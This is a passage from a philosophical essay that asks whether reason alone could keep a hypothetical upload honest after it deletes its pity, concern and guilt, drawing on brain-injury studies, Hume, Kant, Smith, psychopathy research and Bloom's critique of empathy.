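Surgery and injury can cause a more limited loss than dementia, and the damage doesn't keep spreading. The relevant area is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, behind the forehead. In Blair's account, this region uses expected good and bad outcomes to guide decisions.

Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described the best-known patient, EVR, in 1985. He was a successful accountant with a family when, at 35, he had an operation to remove a tumour pressing on both frontal lobes. Afterwards his intelligence was still well above average, but he put his savings into a business with a disreputable partner, against advice, and went bankrupt. He lost several jobs and was divorced twice. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours, as he compared the menus, seating and atmosphere of each.

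In later tests EVR could think of sensible ways to handle social problems, predict their consequences and reason about moral dilemmas at least as maturely as most adults, but he lacked a normal emotional reaction. Damasio and colleagues found that patients like him had little or no skin response when they simply looked at disturbing pictures. The philosopher Adina Roskies has used such patients to argue against motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act wrong brings some motive not to do it.

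EVR's decisions hurt his family, but he did not become a criminal, and he seems to have harmed himself more than anyone else, mostly through bad judgement. Damasio's explanation is that feelings mark some options as bad before a person has finished thinking about them, and that without those marks every option remains open. A director that wanted to stop agonising over the closure order could therefore end up deliberating for longer if an edit removed too much feeling, perhaps spending a subjective year on a minor choice such as which removal firm to hire.

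In a 1996 study of Vietnam veterans, Jordan Grafman and colleagues found that those with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobes scored higher for aggression and violence than those with brain damage elsewhere or none. The aggression was more often verbal than physical. As with dementia, some of it may have come from a short temper rather than a lack of pity.

Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) tested six people with ventromedial damage acquired in adulthood, who had reduced empathy and guilt. Like everyone else, they said they would not abandon a baby to escape the burden of looking after it. But they were much more likely than others to say they would do something terrible to save several people, such as smothering their own baby so its crying would not reveal a group of villagers hiding from soldiers. So losing these feelings changed their answers where a strong aversion conflicted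 with a good reason to override it, but did not make them approve of selfish cruelty.

The closure order is one of the hard cases, because the director has reasons for it, people will suffer, and the only obstacle is a feeling. These patients might well sign it. Whether that would be a mistake depends on how good the director's reasons are, and an aversion to signing can't be used to judge that.

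### When the damage comes in childhood

People who suffer the same damage in early childhood turn out much worse. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) studied two young adults, one run over at 15 months and the other operated on for a tumour at three months. Both grew up in stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings turned out fine. But the two stole, lied, attacked people, neglected their own children and showed no remorse. Unlike EVR, they also reasoned poorly about moral problems. Their answers, like a young child's, were mainly about avoiding punishment.

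Two people is a small sample, and researchers are more likely to hear about an injured child who grows up to steal than about one who doesn't. Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) made a more systematic comparison. They asked people with ventromedial damage about breaking moral rules or hurting others for their own benefit. Those injured during childhood or adolescence approved of such acts more often than a comparison group without the damage. Those injured as adults rejected selfish rule-breaking as firmly as the comparison group did.

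The obvious interpretation is that people need these feelings to learn morality but can keep much of what they have learned after the feelings weaken. Young brains usually compensate for injury better than old ones, so we would expect the patients injured early in life to do better than those injured as adults. Missed learning is a more plausible explanation for why they did worse.

But Taber-Thomas and colleagues recorded only what people said about imaginary situations, and some people with frontotemporal dementia steal even though they give normal answers about right and wrong. The patients injured early in life may also have missed more than moral lessons, because the same brain region helps people learn from any reward or punishment. An upload edited in middle age would already have learned moral lessons and how to respond to other rewards and punishments.

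### A narrower loss: patient S.M.

The patient known as S.M. has a more specific loss, mainly of fear. A rare genetic disease destroyed her amygdala on both sides of the brain, probably by late childhood. She has great difficulty recognising fear in faces and feels almost none in situations that terrify other people. When researchers took her to an exotic pet shop, she wanted to touch the dangerous snakes. In a haunted house, she led the way and startled an actor playing a monster.

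S.M. is not a psychopath, although a simple version of Blair's theory, which gives the amygdala a central role, implies that she should be dangerous. She is sociable and rather too trusting, has raised three sons, and has been the victim of threats and violence more often than the cause. In 2006 Daniel Tranel and colleagues reported that two clinical psychologists, who interviewed her without knowing about her condition, saw her as a resilient survivor of a hard life.

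S.M.'s planning and self-control are largely intact, as the director's would be, so her case is some evidence that a person can lose a moral signal without losing everything that depends on it. She may recognise distress from crying or from what people tell her, and she may have learned to care about others before the disease had done its full damage. But fear is different from pity, and she still seems to feel concern for people. Her case is therefore mildly encouraging about an edit that removes only shared distress, but not about one that removes concern or guilt.

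### How long moral learning lasts

EVR and the other adult patients give some reason to expect that moral learning from before the edit would protect the edited director's conduct for a while. The protection may be stronger than it was in these patients. On Blair's account, ventromedial damage interferes even with aversions learned decades earlier, and the edit could leave those aversions intact.

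Nobody knows how long these habits would last. Dementia is poor evidence, because when a patient's behaviour gets worse, the habits may be fading or the disease may have reached another part of the brain. Stable injuries are better evidence, and EVR did not become violent in the years after his operation. But he had a few decades to change, and a fast enough director could live through as many in a couple of weeks, with plenty of opportunities to notice that they no longer felt anything when they hurt someone.

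The director's moral learning may also have gaps. The people it grew up among taught it not to steal, hit or break promises to a neighbour, but not how many copies of itself could fairly vote on a closure, or what it owed to four thousand people who couldn't think fast enough to answer it. When a person with working feelings meets a new kind of wrong, pity can stop them before they have worked out the rule. The edited director would have to recognise the wrong by its resemblance to one it already knew.

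## Whether reason alone can sustain morality

Patients who lose their moral feelings in middle age can often still say what is right, but the disease or injury has usually damaged other abilities too. Philosophers have argued for nearly three centuries about a mind that loses only its moral feelings.

Suppose the director makes all three edits, so that it no longer shares anyone's distress, cares about anyone for their own sake or feels guilt. Its intelligence, memory and moral beliefs are unchanged. When it then opens the closure order, it remembers its promise to the families and still believes that breaking that promise for money would be wrong. It also knows that closing the settlement would be very profitable and that nobody could punish it.

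*Sentimentalism* is the view that moral judgement or moral motivation depends on emotions. *Rationalism* is the view that reasoning alone can yield moral judgement and move us to act on it. Sentimentalist theories don't always predict that the director will sign, nor do rationalist theories always predict that it will refuse. A director that refuses on the first morning might also sign later, after a century of its own time.

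### Hume on reason and motive

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, from *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that reason compares ideas, as in arithmetic, and finds out what causes what, but that neither activity motivates anyone by itself. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what he owes. If he cared about neither the debt nor the consequences of leaving it unpaid, the total would not move him to act.

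Hume concludes that reason cannot stop anyone from acting either. Only an opposing impulse can stop an impulse, and if reason could produce one, it could also start an action by itself. A desire also cannot be false, any more than thirst can. It is unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. For Hume, then, a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than get a scratch on his finger is not reasoning badly.

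Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a later chapter of the same book, applies this to morality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* sets out the argument in three steps:

1. Moral distinctions can influence what people do.
2. Reason alone cannot influence what people do.
3. So moral distinctions do not come from reason alone.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second step. Hume supports that step with examples of people working out how to get something they already want, but such examples can't show that reason never works in any other way.

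Hume's theory implies that, on the first morning, the director would be indifferent to the promise. It would know that breaking the promise was wrong, or at least that people call it wrong, but would sign if the money served anything it still wanted. But Hume also thought that people mistake some calm desires for reason, such as benevolence, kindness to children and a general aversion to evil as such. An upload that removed its intense, painful feelings and still kept its promises might conclude that reason had motivated it all along. If calm benevolence had actually motivated it, a more thorough edit would remove that too, and by the time the upload discovered its mistake, it would no longer care.

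Hume's remarks on philosophy suggest that reason alone may not sustain morality in the long run. Hume says that the conclusions of a difficult argument seem convincing in the study but vanish when we return to ordinary business, so we have to work through the whole argument again to feel their force. An upload with a perfect memory could take a fraction of a second to rerun a proof that promises are binding, but it would still need a motive to do so.

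### Prinz and Nichols

The philosopher Jesse Prinz would say that the director could not keep its moral beliefs. He argues in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007) that believing an act is wrong means having a sentiment against it, which is a disposition to feel guilt at doing it and anger at others who do it. Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, reports that Prinz therefore thinks psychopaths only seem to understand morality. On this view, the edited director would still use the word "wrong" but without the sentiment, much as a colourblind person can say that ripe tomatoes are red without seeing the colour.

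The director deleted guilt but not anger, so Prinz's theory implies that it might still condemn other people's wrongdoing but not its own. For example, it could be furious with a contractor who broke an agreement, yet feel no guilt about breaking one itself.

Reichlin explains in *The Neosentimentalist Argument Against Moral Rationalism* that, for Shaun Nichols, moral judgement depends on both a mechanism of concern that reacts to suffering and a body of rules about what people may do. Concern alone is not enough, since an earthquake arouses concern but nobody thinks the earthquake has done wrong. Children need the mechanism to acquire morality. Adults can often judge from the rules without feeling anything at the time, but Nichols doubts that their judgement would work if the mechanism were missing altogether.

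On this account the director would probably judge normally at first, but trouble would come when it revised its rules. Nichols suggests that a rule is more likely to survive across generations if it forbids something people already find upsetting. He was writing about cultures, but a very long-lived mind might change in a similar way. The edited director would feel no more strongly about a rule against evicting the sick than about a rule for laying out invoices, and it might drop either rule when keeping it became inconvenient. Reichlin points out that some rules last for other reasons, such as their usefulness. But keeping promises is much less useful to the director in its dealings with the settlement than in its dealings with banks.

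Nichols has also imagined rational Martians whose emotions differ from ours. According to a discussion of that argument published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), people may be appalled by what the Martians do but cannot say they have made an intellectual mistake. The edited director would be in much the same position as the Martians, except that it could remember once being appalled by such things.

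### Kant's philanthropist

In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), usually known as the *Groundwork*, Immanuel Kant describes something close to the test case. He imagines a philanthropist whose own sorrows have extinguished all sympathy for others. The man makes himself help them anyway, simply because it is his duty, and Kant says his help now has genuine moral worth for the first time. Kant is just as confident about a man born with little sympathy, provided he is upright.

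Such a man can work out his duty without feeling anything. Kant's method is to ask whether he could will that everyone act on the same principle. The director's principle might be "I will break a promise whenever it is safe and profitable." If everybody did that, nobody would believe promises, and people would stop making them. The director would therefore be relying on others to follow a rule from which it exempted itself. It could still follow this reasoning after the edit and, in Kant's view, act on the conclusion out of respect for the moral law.

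Kant claims that this is possible and admirable, not that it is likely. He warns in the same book that coolness makes a villain "far more dangerous". So a director with a good will would keep the promise on the first morning and could keep it for ever, while one that had depended on pity to stay decent would become a calmer and more capable wrongdoer. A director could hardly tell beforehand which kind it was. In the later *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, Kant says that nobody can see far enough into their own heart to be sure of their motive for even a single act, and that many people with long, blameless lives have merely been lucky in the temptations they escaped.

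### Korsgaard, de Lazari-Radek and Singer

Christine Korsgaard, a modern Kantian, argued in a 1986 paper that Hume's argument assumes its conclusion. If reason can only find means to what we already want, it can't supply a motive to keep a promise, but the two sides disagree about whether reason is limited in this way. Korsgaard adds that people sometimes fail to take the means to their own ends. A man with toothache may want it to stop, know that a dentist could stop it, and stay at home out of fear. We call this irrational, which suggests that even ordinary practical reasoning can motivate us only if we respond to it, and that a person can fail to do so.

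In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard argues that a mind able to reflect can step back from any impulse and ask whether it is a reason to act. The answer depends on how the mind sees itself, for example as a parent or as somebody who keeps their word. These roles all depend on the value it places on itself as a being that acts for reasons, and Korsgaard thinks consistency requires it to value other such beings too. On the first morning, the director would presumably still see itself as somebody who keeps their word, and that would motivate it if it was thinking clearly.

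Many philosophers doubt that valuing your own life rationally commits you to valuing other people's. The director could grant that the woman on the porch values her life just as it values its own, and still see no inconsistency in each looking after their own. Korsgaard replies that reasons are public, like the meanings of words, so someone who hears "stop, you're hurting me" cannot treat it as mere noise. Most listeners can't, but that may be because they already care a little about the speaker.

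Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer rely on a different kind of reasoning in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). They follow the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought that careful reflection reveals some moral truths to be self-evident. One is that, seen from no particular person's standpoint, any individual's good matters no more than any other's. It troubled Sidgwick that putting one's own interests first also seemed rational, and he never resolved the conflict. De Lazari-Radek and Singer try to resolve it with an argument from evolution. They argue that natural selection would have given us a strong sense that our own survival matters most whether or not this is true, so we should distrust that sense. Selection is unlikely to have favoured equal concern for strangers, so a belief in that is more likely to come from reason.

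If they are right, the edited director could still see that four thousand residents count for more than its profits, and might even see it more clearly with no favourites to distract it. But they are utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, so they would also tell it to break the promise if closing the settlement really did more good. On their view, the residents' welfare gives the director a reason to act whether or not it feels inclined to, so it could recognise that reason and still ignore it.

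### The feelings Kant and Smith keep

Kant is much less hostile to feeling in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (1797), which lists moral feeling, conscience, love of one's neighbour and self-respect as things a person must already have before duty can bind them. Moral feeling is the pleasure or displeasure we feel when we notice that an act agrees or conflicts with duty. Kant argues that nobody can have a duty to acquire it, because a person without it would be "morally dead" and would not recognise any duties.

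Kant distinguishes feelings that come before any thought of the moral law from feelings that follow it. Pity for the woman on the porch is the first kind, and Kant thinks a person can do their duty without it. Guilt at the thought of breaking a promise is the second kind. The story of the philanthropist does not separate the director's edits in this way, because the philanthropist had lost only his sympathy. If the guilt edit removed all displeasure at doing wrong, then by Kant's own account the director could no longer be moved by duty.

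Kant compares remorse to grief and fear in how it affects us, and an edit that removed only this pain might leave the director's respect for the moral law intact. *Kant on moral feeling and respect* observes that Kant at first treated respect for the law and moral feeling as the same thing, and later discussed them separately. So it is unclear whether he thought one could survive without the other.

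Kant would also have objected to deleting the pity, even though the philanthropist managed without it. Fahmy (2009), in *Active Sympathetic Participation*, discusses a passage in which Kant says that we should cultivate our compassionate feelings, and should not avoid sickrooms or debtors' prisons to spare ourselves painful ones. Deleting pity would be another way to avoid those painful feelings. Fahmy argues that shared feelings also teach us how other people are hurt, including by things that would not hurt us. A man who doesn't mind criticism of his cooking can learn that other people do by wincing at someone else's embarrassment. The edited director would keep what it had already learned this way but could learn nothing more from shared feelings. A hundred years later, it might misjudge what humiliates its tenants because it was relying on what humiliated people in its youth.

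Two of Kant's remarks suggest that the director would also find it harder than the philanthropist to stay good. Kant says that virtue can never settle into a habit and that it declines if it is not improving. But he also says that a person who keeps doing good to others eventually comes to love them, even if he did not at first. The philanthropist's feelings could therefore grow back as he worked, while the director's could return only if it chose to restore them.

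Adam Smith, whom philosophers usually count as a sentimentalist, gave pity little credit for moral restraint. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he asks how a humane European would react if an earthquake swallowed up China. The man would express sincere sorrow and then sleep soundly, though he would lie awake if he expected to lose his little finger the next day. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing a hundred million strangers to save the finger. Smith thought benevolence was far too feeble to explain this. He attributed the man's restraint to "reason, principle, conscience", an imagined impartial spectator who reminds him that he is only one person among many.

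This is less rationalist than it sounds, because Smith thinks people listen to the spectator out of a love of what is honourable and noble, and a dread of the inward disgrace of wronging someone, which he says every fairly honest man fears more than any outward misfortune. That dread is very like anticipatory guilt, perhaps with some shame mixed in. If Smith is right, the director would lose little if its pity were deleted, but deleting its guilt would remove much of what it had been calling reason.

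The edits would still leave the director its pride, which might be enough on the first morning. It could refuse to sign because it didn't want to be a director that breaks its word. Smith thought people learn to govern themselves by imagining how they look to others, and that loud, mistaken opinions can shake even a sound inner judge. If the director spent decades among its own edited copies, the others watching it would be no more shocked by a broken promise than it was.

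### The argument from psychopaths

In 2002 Nichols used psychopaths to argue against rationalism. In outline, the argument runs:

1. If moral judgement comes from reason alone, anyone whose moral judgement is defective must have some defect of reason.
2. Psychopaths' moral judgement is defective.
3. Psychopaths have no relevant defect of reason.
4. So moral judgement does not come from reason alone.

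Nichols supported the second premise with Blair's 1995 experiment, in which psychopaths distinguished less sharply between hitting somebody and talking in class. For the third, Nichols considered which rational ability psychopaths might lack. The ability to take another person's point of view seems a good candidate, but autistic children often find that difficult and still tell the two kinds of wrongdoing apart.

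The second premise now looks doubtful, because Sackris reports that every later attempt to reproduce Blair's result failed. If psychopaths judge much as other people do, they seem to be evidence for the opposite conclusion, since their weak feelings haven't impaired their judgement. But this evidence is also shaky, because researchers are unsure whether psychopaths lack these feelings. Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, finds no compelling evidence that emotions are either necessary or sufficient for moral judgement.

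Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, disputes the third premise, arguing that psychopaths' practical reasoning is impaired and that rationalists can therefore explain their immorality as well as sentimentalists can. That is plausible for psychopaths who act impulsively and plan badly, but less plausible for the callous traits of psychopathy, which were not associated with any deficit in planning or self-control. *On Rational Amoralists* raises a more general problem. If "irrational" means bad at achieving one's own goals, the evidence doesn't support calling amoral people irrational, and other meanings of the word have conceptual problems. One could, for instance, count indifference to others as irrational, but changing the definition would not make anyone safer.

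Joshua May, in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), also thinks that psychopaths have trouble with attention and learning, and argues more broadly that emotions influence moral judgement less than psychologists once believed. In some well-known experiments, people who were made to feel disgusted, for example by a bad smell, reportedly judged wrongdoing more harshly. When Landy and Goodwin combined such experiments in 2015, the average effect was tiny (d = 0.11) and disappeared once they allowed for unpublished results. This counts against the idea that passing feelings drive our judgements, but it has little bearing on a mind that has lost guilt permanently, because the experiments tested the effect of a brief feeling rather than the loss of a lasting capacity.

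The remaining option is to reject the first premise. Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, accepts that psychopaths' problem is emotional, and uses Damasio's work to argue that emotion is part of how people respond to reasons. Reichlin similarly concedes that people may need some capacity for feeling to acquire morality, but says that adults also examine and endorse their rules by reflection, and often judge without any emotion at the time. Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, also concludes that the evidence is compatible with rationalism.

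Maibom and Coates both defend rationalism, but their arguments have opposite implications for the director. If Maibom is right that psychopaths behave badly because they reason badly, a director whose reasoning is intact need not turn out like them. If Coates is right that feeling is part of responding to reasons, the edit would damage the director's reason too, and no intelligence test would detect the damage.

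### Autistic people who act on principle

Jeanette Kennett offered rationalists a more positive argument in a 2002 paper on autism. Kennett described autistic people who had great difficulty understanding and sharing what others felt, yet cared deeply about doing the right thing. They worked out what was right from rules, observation and explicit reasoning, and took it seriously when they learned they had hurt somebody. If psychopaths and autistic people both lack empathy, and only psychopaths are indifferent to morality, then a lack of empathy can't explain that indifference. Kennett thought, much as Kant had, that morality depends on a concern to act on reasons, which psychopaths lack.

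Researchers have more recently disputed the assumption that autistic people lack affective empathy. In 2008 Dziobek and colleagues found that adults with Asperger syndrome, then a separate diagnosis, were worse than others at working out what people in photographs were feeling, but were just as emotionally concerned for them. In 2010 Geoffrey Bird and colleagues scanned people's brains while someone close to them received a painful shock. Weak empathic responses were associated with alexithymia, difficulty identifying one's own emotions, and not with autism itself. Many autistic people have alexithymia, so earlier researchers may have confused the two.

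So the people Kennett described probably did care when others suffered, once they realised it was happening. They show that someone can be thoroughly moral while finding it hard to read other people. The edited director, by contrast, could understand the residents' letters perfectly and not care about what was in them.

The philosopher Victoria McGeer raised another objection: autistic people's respect for rules may itself be emotional. Many of them are distressed by disorder and unfairness, and value consistency for its own sake. Her suggestion defends sentimentalism only by allowing that quite different feelings can support a conscience. This is mildly encouraging about the director, which might still care deeply about consistency after deleting its pity and guilt. But it would need to have cared about consistency beforehand, and it could be consistent while breaking its promises to everyone.

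### The amoralist

Motivational internalism holds that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motive with it. If this is true, the director cannot keep its moral beliefs while being wholly indifferent to them. The obvious counterexample is the *amoralist*, an imaginary person who says, "Yes, I know it's wrong, but why should that matter to me?" Internalists usually answer that the amoralist is not making a moral judgement, but using "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean "what other people call wrong", as an atheist might explain which foods are sinful in someone else's religion.

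Lawyers make a similar distinction. As The Brains Blog's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* explains, many insanity defences depend on whether defendants could appreciate that what they did was wrong, and a person may know that the law forbids an act without appreciating its moral significance. But drawing the line there can make internalism true by definition, because if we only call a judgement sincere when it motivates someone, no sincere judgement can fail to motivate.

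Nichols asked ordinary people about a psychopath who claims to know that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care, and most said that he really did understand it was wrong. Reichlin is not persuaded by this appeal to general opinion, and notes that by Nichols's own test psychopaths lack the capacity for moral judgement. Nichols does seem to need psychopaths to fail at moral judgement in one argument and succeed at it in the other.

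Adina Roskies looked for a real amoralist among people like EVR, whose ventromedial damage came in adulthood. In a 2003 paper, Roskies argued that these patients keep their moral knowledge, so their moral judgements are sincere, but they often don't act on them. Roskies took their missing skin-conductance responses as a sign that they also lacked the motive to. If so, sincere moral judgement doesn't guarantee motivation, contrary to what internalists claim. Roskies added that internalists can avoid this conclusion only by weakening their claim, for example to "a moral judgement motivates anyone who is practically rational", and that this risks making it trivial.

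Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied in 2008 that Roskies had evidence about the wrong kind of judgement. Internalism is most plausible for judgements people make on the spot about their own conduct, such as "I must not do this now". The patients' good answers concerned hypothetical cases, often about other people. Nobody had shown that EVR ever thought "this is wrong" at the moment of decision and felt no reluctance. His flat skin response to a disturbing picture did not show that he had no motive to behave well either. His most obvious failures were foolish investments and chronic indecision, which are not especially immoral.

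That reply seems fair, but it does little to show that the director is safe to trust. The director could make the right judgement in every ethics seminar and still not make it when signing, because nothing drew its attention to the promise. The driver with dementia who left the scene of an accident could also say, when asked, that leaving was wrong.

Even the strongest internalism implies only that moral beliefs provide *some* motive to act on them. In the earlier trust game, a trustee whose moral beliefs moved it only as much as a sensitivity to guilt (θ) of 0.1 would satisfy any internalist. With no penalty to fear, that trustee would still keep the investor's 10, because its moral motive against doing so would be equivalent to losing only 1.

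Zarpentine argues that the danger for rationalists goes further. They hold that moral requirements are requirements of reason. If a perfectly rational amoralist is possible, and reason therefore doesn't require anyone to be moral, they seem forced to conclude that there are no moral requirements at all. Zarpentine thinks it may be better to give up rationalism and keep morality. But if the director persuaded itself that reason doesn't oblige it to keep the promise, it could use the rationalist's argument to tell the residents that it has no moral obligation to do so.

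### Finding out, caring and holding out

The director needs reason to do several jobs, and reason could succeed at one and fail at another.

Reason is probably good at finding out what is right, at least with some help. Even Hume agreed that reason discovers what our actions will cause. An intelligent director could work out who would be harmed by a closure, notice when it was making an exception of itself, and correct other people's prejudices. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think reason can also supply the starting point, that everyone's good matters equally. If it can't, the director could still use the starting point it inherited, much as someone who has gone deaf can still believe that Mozart sounds better than a car alarm, because they remember the difference and other people confirm it. But if the director came to suspect that its old belief had rested only on a feeling, it might be less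 willing to trust its former self's judgment.

It is much harder to establish whether reason can also make a mind care, because every human example had feelings as well. Singer has written about Zell Kravinsky, an American who gave away most of a property fortune and then donated a kidney to a stranger. Kravinsky reasoned that the operation carried about a 1 in 4,000 risk of death, so keeping the kidney would have meant valuing his own life at 4,000 times the stranger's. This calculation probably influenced his decision, but it would persuade only someone who already cared about the stranger's life, and Kravinsky's feelings could have made him care.

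Strong interests are the hardest thing for reason to resist, partly because they can corrupt the reasoning itself. Reichlin describes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that most moral argument resembles a lawyer defending a verdict already reached. Reichlin thinks this leaves too little room for honest reflection, and it probably does, but people do argue this way when they want something. In experiments that Batson ran in the 1990s, participants had to assign the more attractive of two tasks to themselves or to a stranger. Many agreed that tossing a coin was fair and did so in private, yet far more than half of them got the better task. They knew what fairness required, but self-interest still decided the result. May takes some comfort from this, since people who didn't care about morality wouldn't need a coin, but caring about it didn't make the outcome fair to the stranger.

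An upload would face such temptations many times. Suppose the director meets one serious temptation per week of its own time and resists 999 in 1,000 through reason alone. Its chance of resisting 1,000 in a row is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If it ran at a thousand times human speed, it would face that many in one calendar week. If guilt would have prevented nine in ten of the lapses, the unedited director's chance would be about 90%. These figures are invented, and they treat each temptation as independent, whereas in practice a mind that had broken one promise and felt nothing about it would have a precedent for breaking the next.

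## The argument that empathy is a biased guide

The director might say that its pity was never a good guide. Pity led it to picture one woman on her porch, but not the other 3,999 residents or anyone who might benefit from the money the closure would save. The psychologist Paul Bloom and the sentimentalist Jesse Prinz argue that empathy usually works this way, and that people would behave better if they relied on it less. If they are right, at least one of the director's edits might make it safer.

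Put together, their case has four premises:

1. Empathy favours people who are near us, who resemble us, or whom we think about one at a time.
2. It does not grow with the number of people who need help.
3. It can make us cruel to anyone who has hurt the person we feel for.
4. Other motives can do the good that empathy does.

Hardly anyone denies the first three premises, which show only that empathy leads to mistakes. But a flawed guide is still worth having if nothing else would do its job. The case for removing empathy therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise.

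### What Bloom and Prinz recommend

In the 2014 essay *Against Empathy*, Bloom uses "empathy" to mean experiencing the world as you think another person does (affective empathy). He contrasts it with compassion, or empathic concern, which can move someone to help a grieving friend without sharing the grief. Bloom wants people to act from compassion and use reasoning to decide whom to help and how.

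Bloom's argument therefore supports, at most, the edit that removes shared distress. In *Against Empathy* (2016), a talk published by the Carnegie Council, he agrees that people need some emotional push to do good, and says that guilt, shame, concern for one's reputation and an honest wish for a better world can all provide it. An upload that cited Bloom to justify deleting its concern or guilt would be removing motives he wants to rely on in place of empathy.

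Bloom hesitates even about the first edit. He ended the talk by saying that we are better off without empathy. But in the book he was promoting, he considers how he would genetically engineer a child, which is about as close as he comes to the upload's choice. He writes that he would be wary of removing the child's empathy and would instead make sure that reasoning could direct and override it, as Persson and Savulescu point out in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy* (2017). He treats anger the same way in the 2014 essay, arguing that someone who could never get angry would be the perfect victim. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel remarks in *Empathy, anger and richness of life* (2017) that Bloom's case is less absolute than his summaries make it sound.

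Prinz (2011), in his own *Against Empathy*, goes further and suggests that our best hope of taking an impartial view may lie in "the extirpation of empathy". He would rely instead on emotions such as anger and guilt, attached to types of action rather than to particular victims. On this approach, the director would refuse to sign because it would feel guilty about breaking a promise, whoever lived in the settlement. If it had deleted guilt as well, Prinz's alternative would leave it with little except anger at other people. In a companion paper, excerpted in *Not By Empathy Alone*, Prinz concedes that a capacity for empathy might make us better people, even if it should not be at the centre of our moral lives.

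### Favouring one person or one group

In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*, Batson and colleagues (1995) tested whether empathy for one person makes people unfair to others. They told participants about Sheri Summers, a girl with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for a treatment that would make her more comfortable. Children ahead of her had waited longer or were in greater need. Participants listened to an interview with Sheri after being told either to stay objective or to imagine how she felt. They could then move her to the front of the list. About a third of those told to stay objective did so, compared with nearly three-quarters of those told to imagine her feelings.

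The director could easily make the same mistake. If it put the woman on the porch at the top of the list for ground-floor flats, someone with worse hips might spend the winter climbing stairs.

But the experiment is awkward evidence for Bloom and Prinz. In the companion paper, *Is empathy necessary for morality* (2011), Prinz notes that Batson defines empathy as a response to another person's welfare, which would be better called concern, the feeling that Bloom and Prinz prefer. If concern for Sheri moved her up the list, a director that deleted only its shared distress might still move the woman up the list for flats. A third of the participants also favoured Sheri after instructions to be objective, so some of the unfairness did not depend on the exercise.

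The tendency to share other people's pain is biased too. Bloom describes an experiment in which male football fans watched another man receive shocks. The parts of their brains that respond to pain became active when he supported their team. When he supported a rival team, this response was weaker and areas associated with pleasure became more active. Prinz cites similar research in which white and Chinese participants responded more strongly to the pain of people of their own ethnicity.

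Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2017), in *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm*, studied how such biases relate to Americans' attitudes to Arabs, Hungarians' to refugees and Greeks' to Germans. In all three cases, people who felt more empathy for their own group were less willing to help the other group and more willing to let its members come to harm, whereas people who felt more empathy for the other group were less willing to see it harmed. This was true even after the researchers allowed for how caring people were in general. These opposite effects may help explain why overall empathy scores predict aggression so poorly, since a single score adds both kinds of empathy together.

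As a simple model, suppose a person's willingness to harm outsiders equals their empathy for their own group minus their empathy for outsiders, each scored from 0 to 10. An edit that deleted all empathy would then set everyone's willingness to 0. Someone who scores 8 for their own group and 3 for outsiders would drop from 5 to 0. Someone who scores 5 for both would stay at 0, and someone who scores 4 for their own group and 7 for outsiders would rise from −3 to 0. These numbers are invented, and the real relation may not be linear all the way down to no empathy. But if the relation is anything like this, deleting empathy makes parochial people safer and unusually generous people more dangerous.

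The director pitied the residents, who probably don't belong to its own group. It may have more in common with its lenders or with other uploads. So in its case, the edit would remove feelings that protected outsiders.

People can also reduce the bias without giving up empathy. *Minding the Gap* (2015), an earlier paper by Bruneau and colleagues, found that short descriptions of individual people narrowed the difference between empathy for one's own group and for another, as did drawing attention away from group membership.

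### Blindness to numbers

Bloom imagines a vaccination programme in which one little girl falls ill and dies. The authorities would probably shut it down, even if it was saving many more children than it harmed, because people can feel for the girl's family but not for children who would have died without the programme. The director could make the same mistake if the dam above the settlement were failing. It can picture the woman leaving her porch, but not the people who would drown in next spring's flood, because those deaths haven't happened yet.

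Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested whether thinking about this bias corrects it. In one experiment, people who had just earned $5 could give some of it to a charity for hungry children. Half read about one girl and half read statistics about millions of people. Some had first read an explanation of how donors respond more to a single victim than to statistics. Their average gifts were:

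| | One girl | Statistics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | $2.83 | $1.17 | $1.66 |
| Explanation first | $1.36 | $1.26 | $0.10 |

The explanation made people almost perfectly impartial, but mainly because they gave less to the girl. Gifts across the two appeals fell by about a third. Likewise, a director that stopped favouring the woman on the porch might treat all four thousand residents equally because it didn't care much about any of them.

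Later evidence undermines this experiment. FORRT's replication atlas lists one attempt to repeat *Sympathy and callousness*, by Maier and colleagues, which failed. Whether donors read about an identified victim explained essentially none of the variation in giving, and at most about 0.3%. A replication with 2,003 people of a related 2005 experiment by Kogut and Ritov also found that people were no more willing to give to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one.

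The failed replications remove some of Bloom's evidence that a name and a face distort our generosity, and some of his critics' evidence that careful thought destroys sympathy without replacing it. The second premise still holds, because people can be blind to numbers, giving about the same for one victim as for a thousand, whether or not they know anyone's name.

Removing shared distress may not correct this bias either. Bloom says that compassion can extend to millions of people but empathy cannot, since it makes sense to be concerned about all the victims of malaria but not to feel all their pain. Persson and Savulescu reply that people's compassion and concern are also stronger for one identifiable person than for an anonymous mass. If so, the director has to correct for numbers by counting, which it can do without deleting anything.

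### Cruelty on a victim's behalf

Bloom also blames empathy for some of the harm done in anger. He and his colleagues told participants about an invented atrocity in which people in Egypt or Kenya kidnapped, tortured and killed journalists, and asked how the American government should respond. The options ranged from doing nothing to a ground invasion. More empathic participants chose more aggressive responses. Bloom adds that organisers of lynchings in the American South typically told stories about white women's suffering, and that politicians still tell stories about victims to win support for war.

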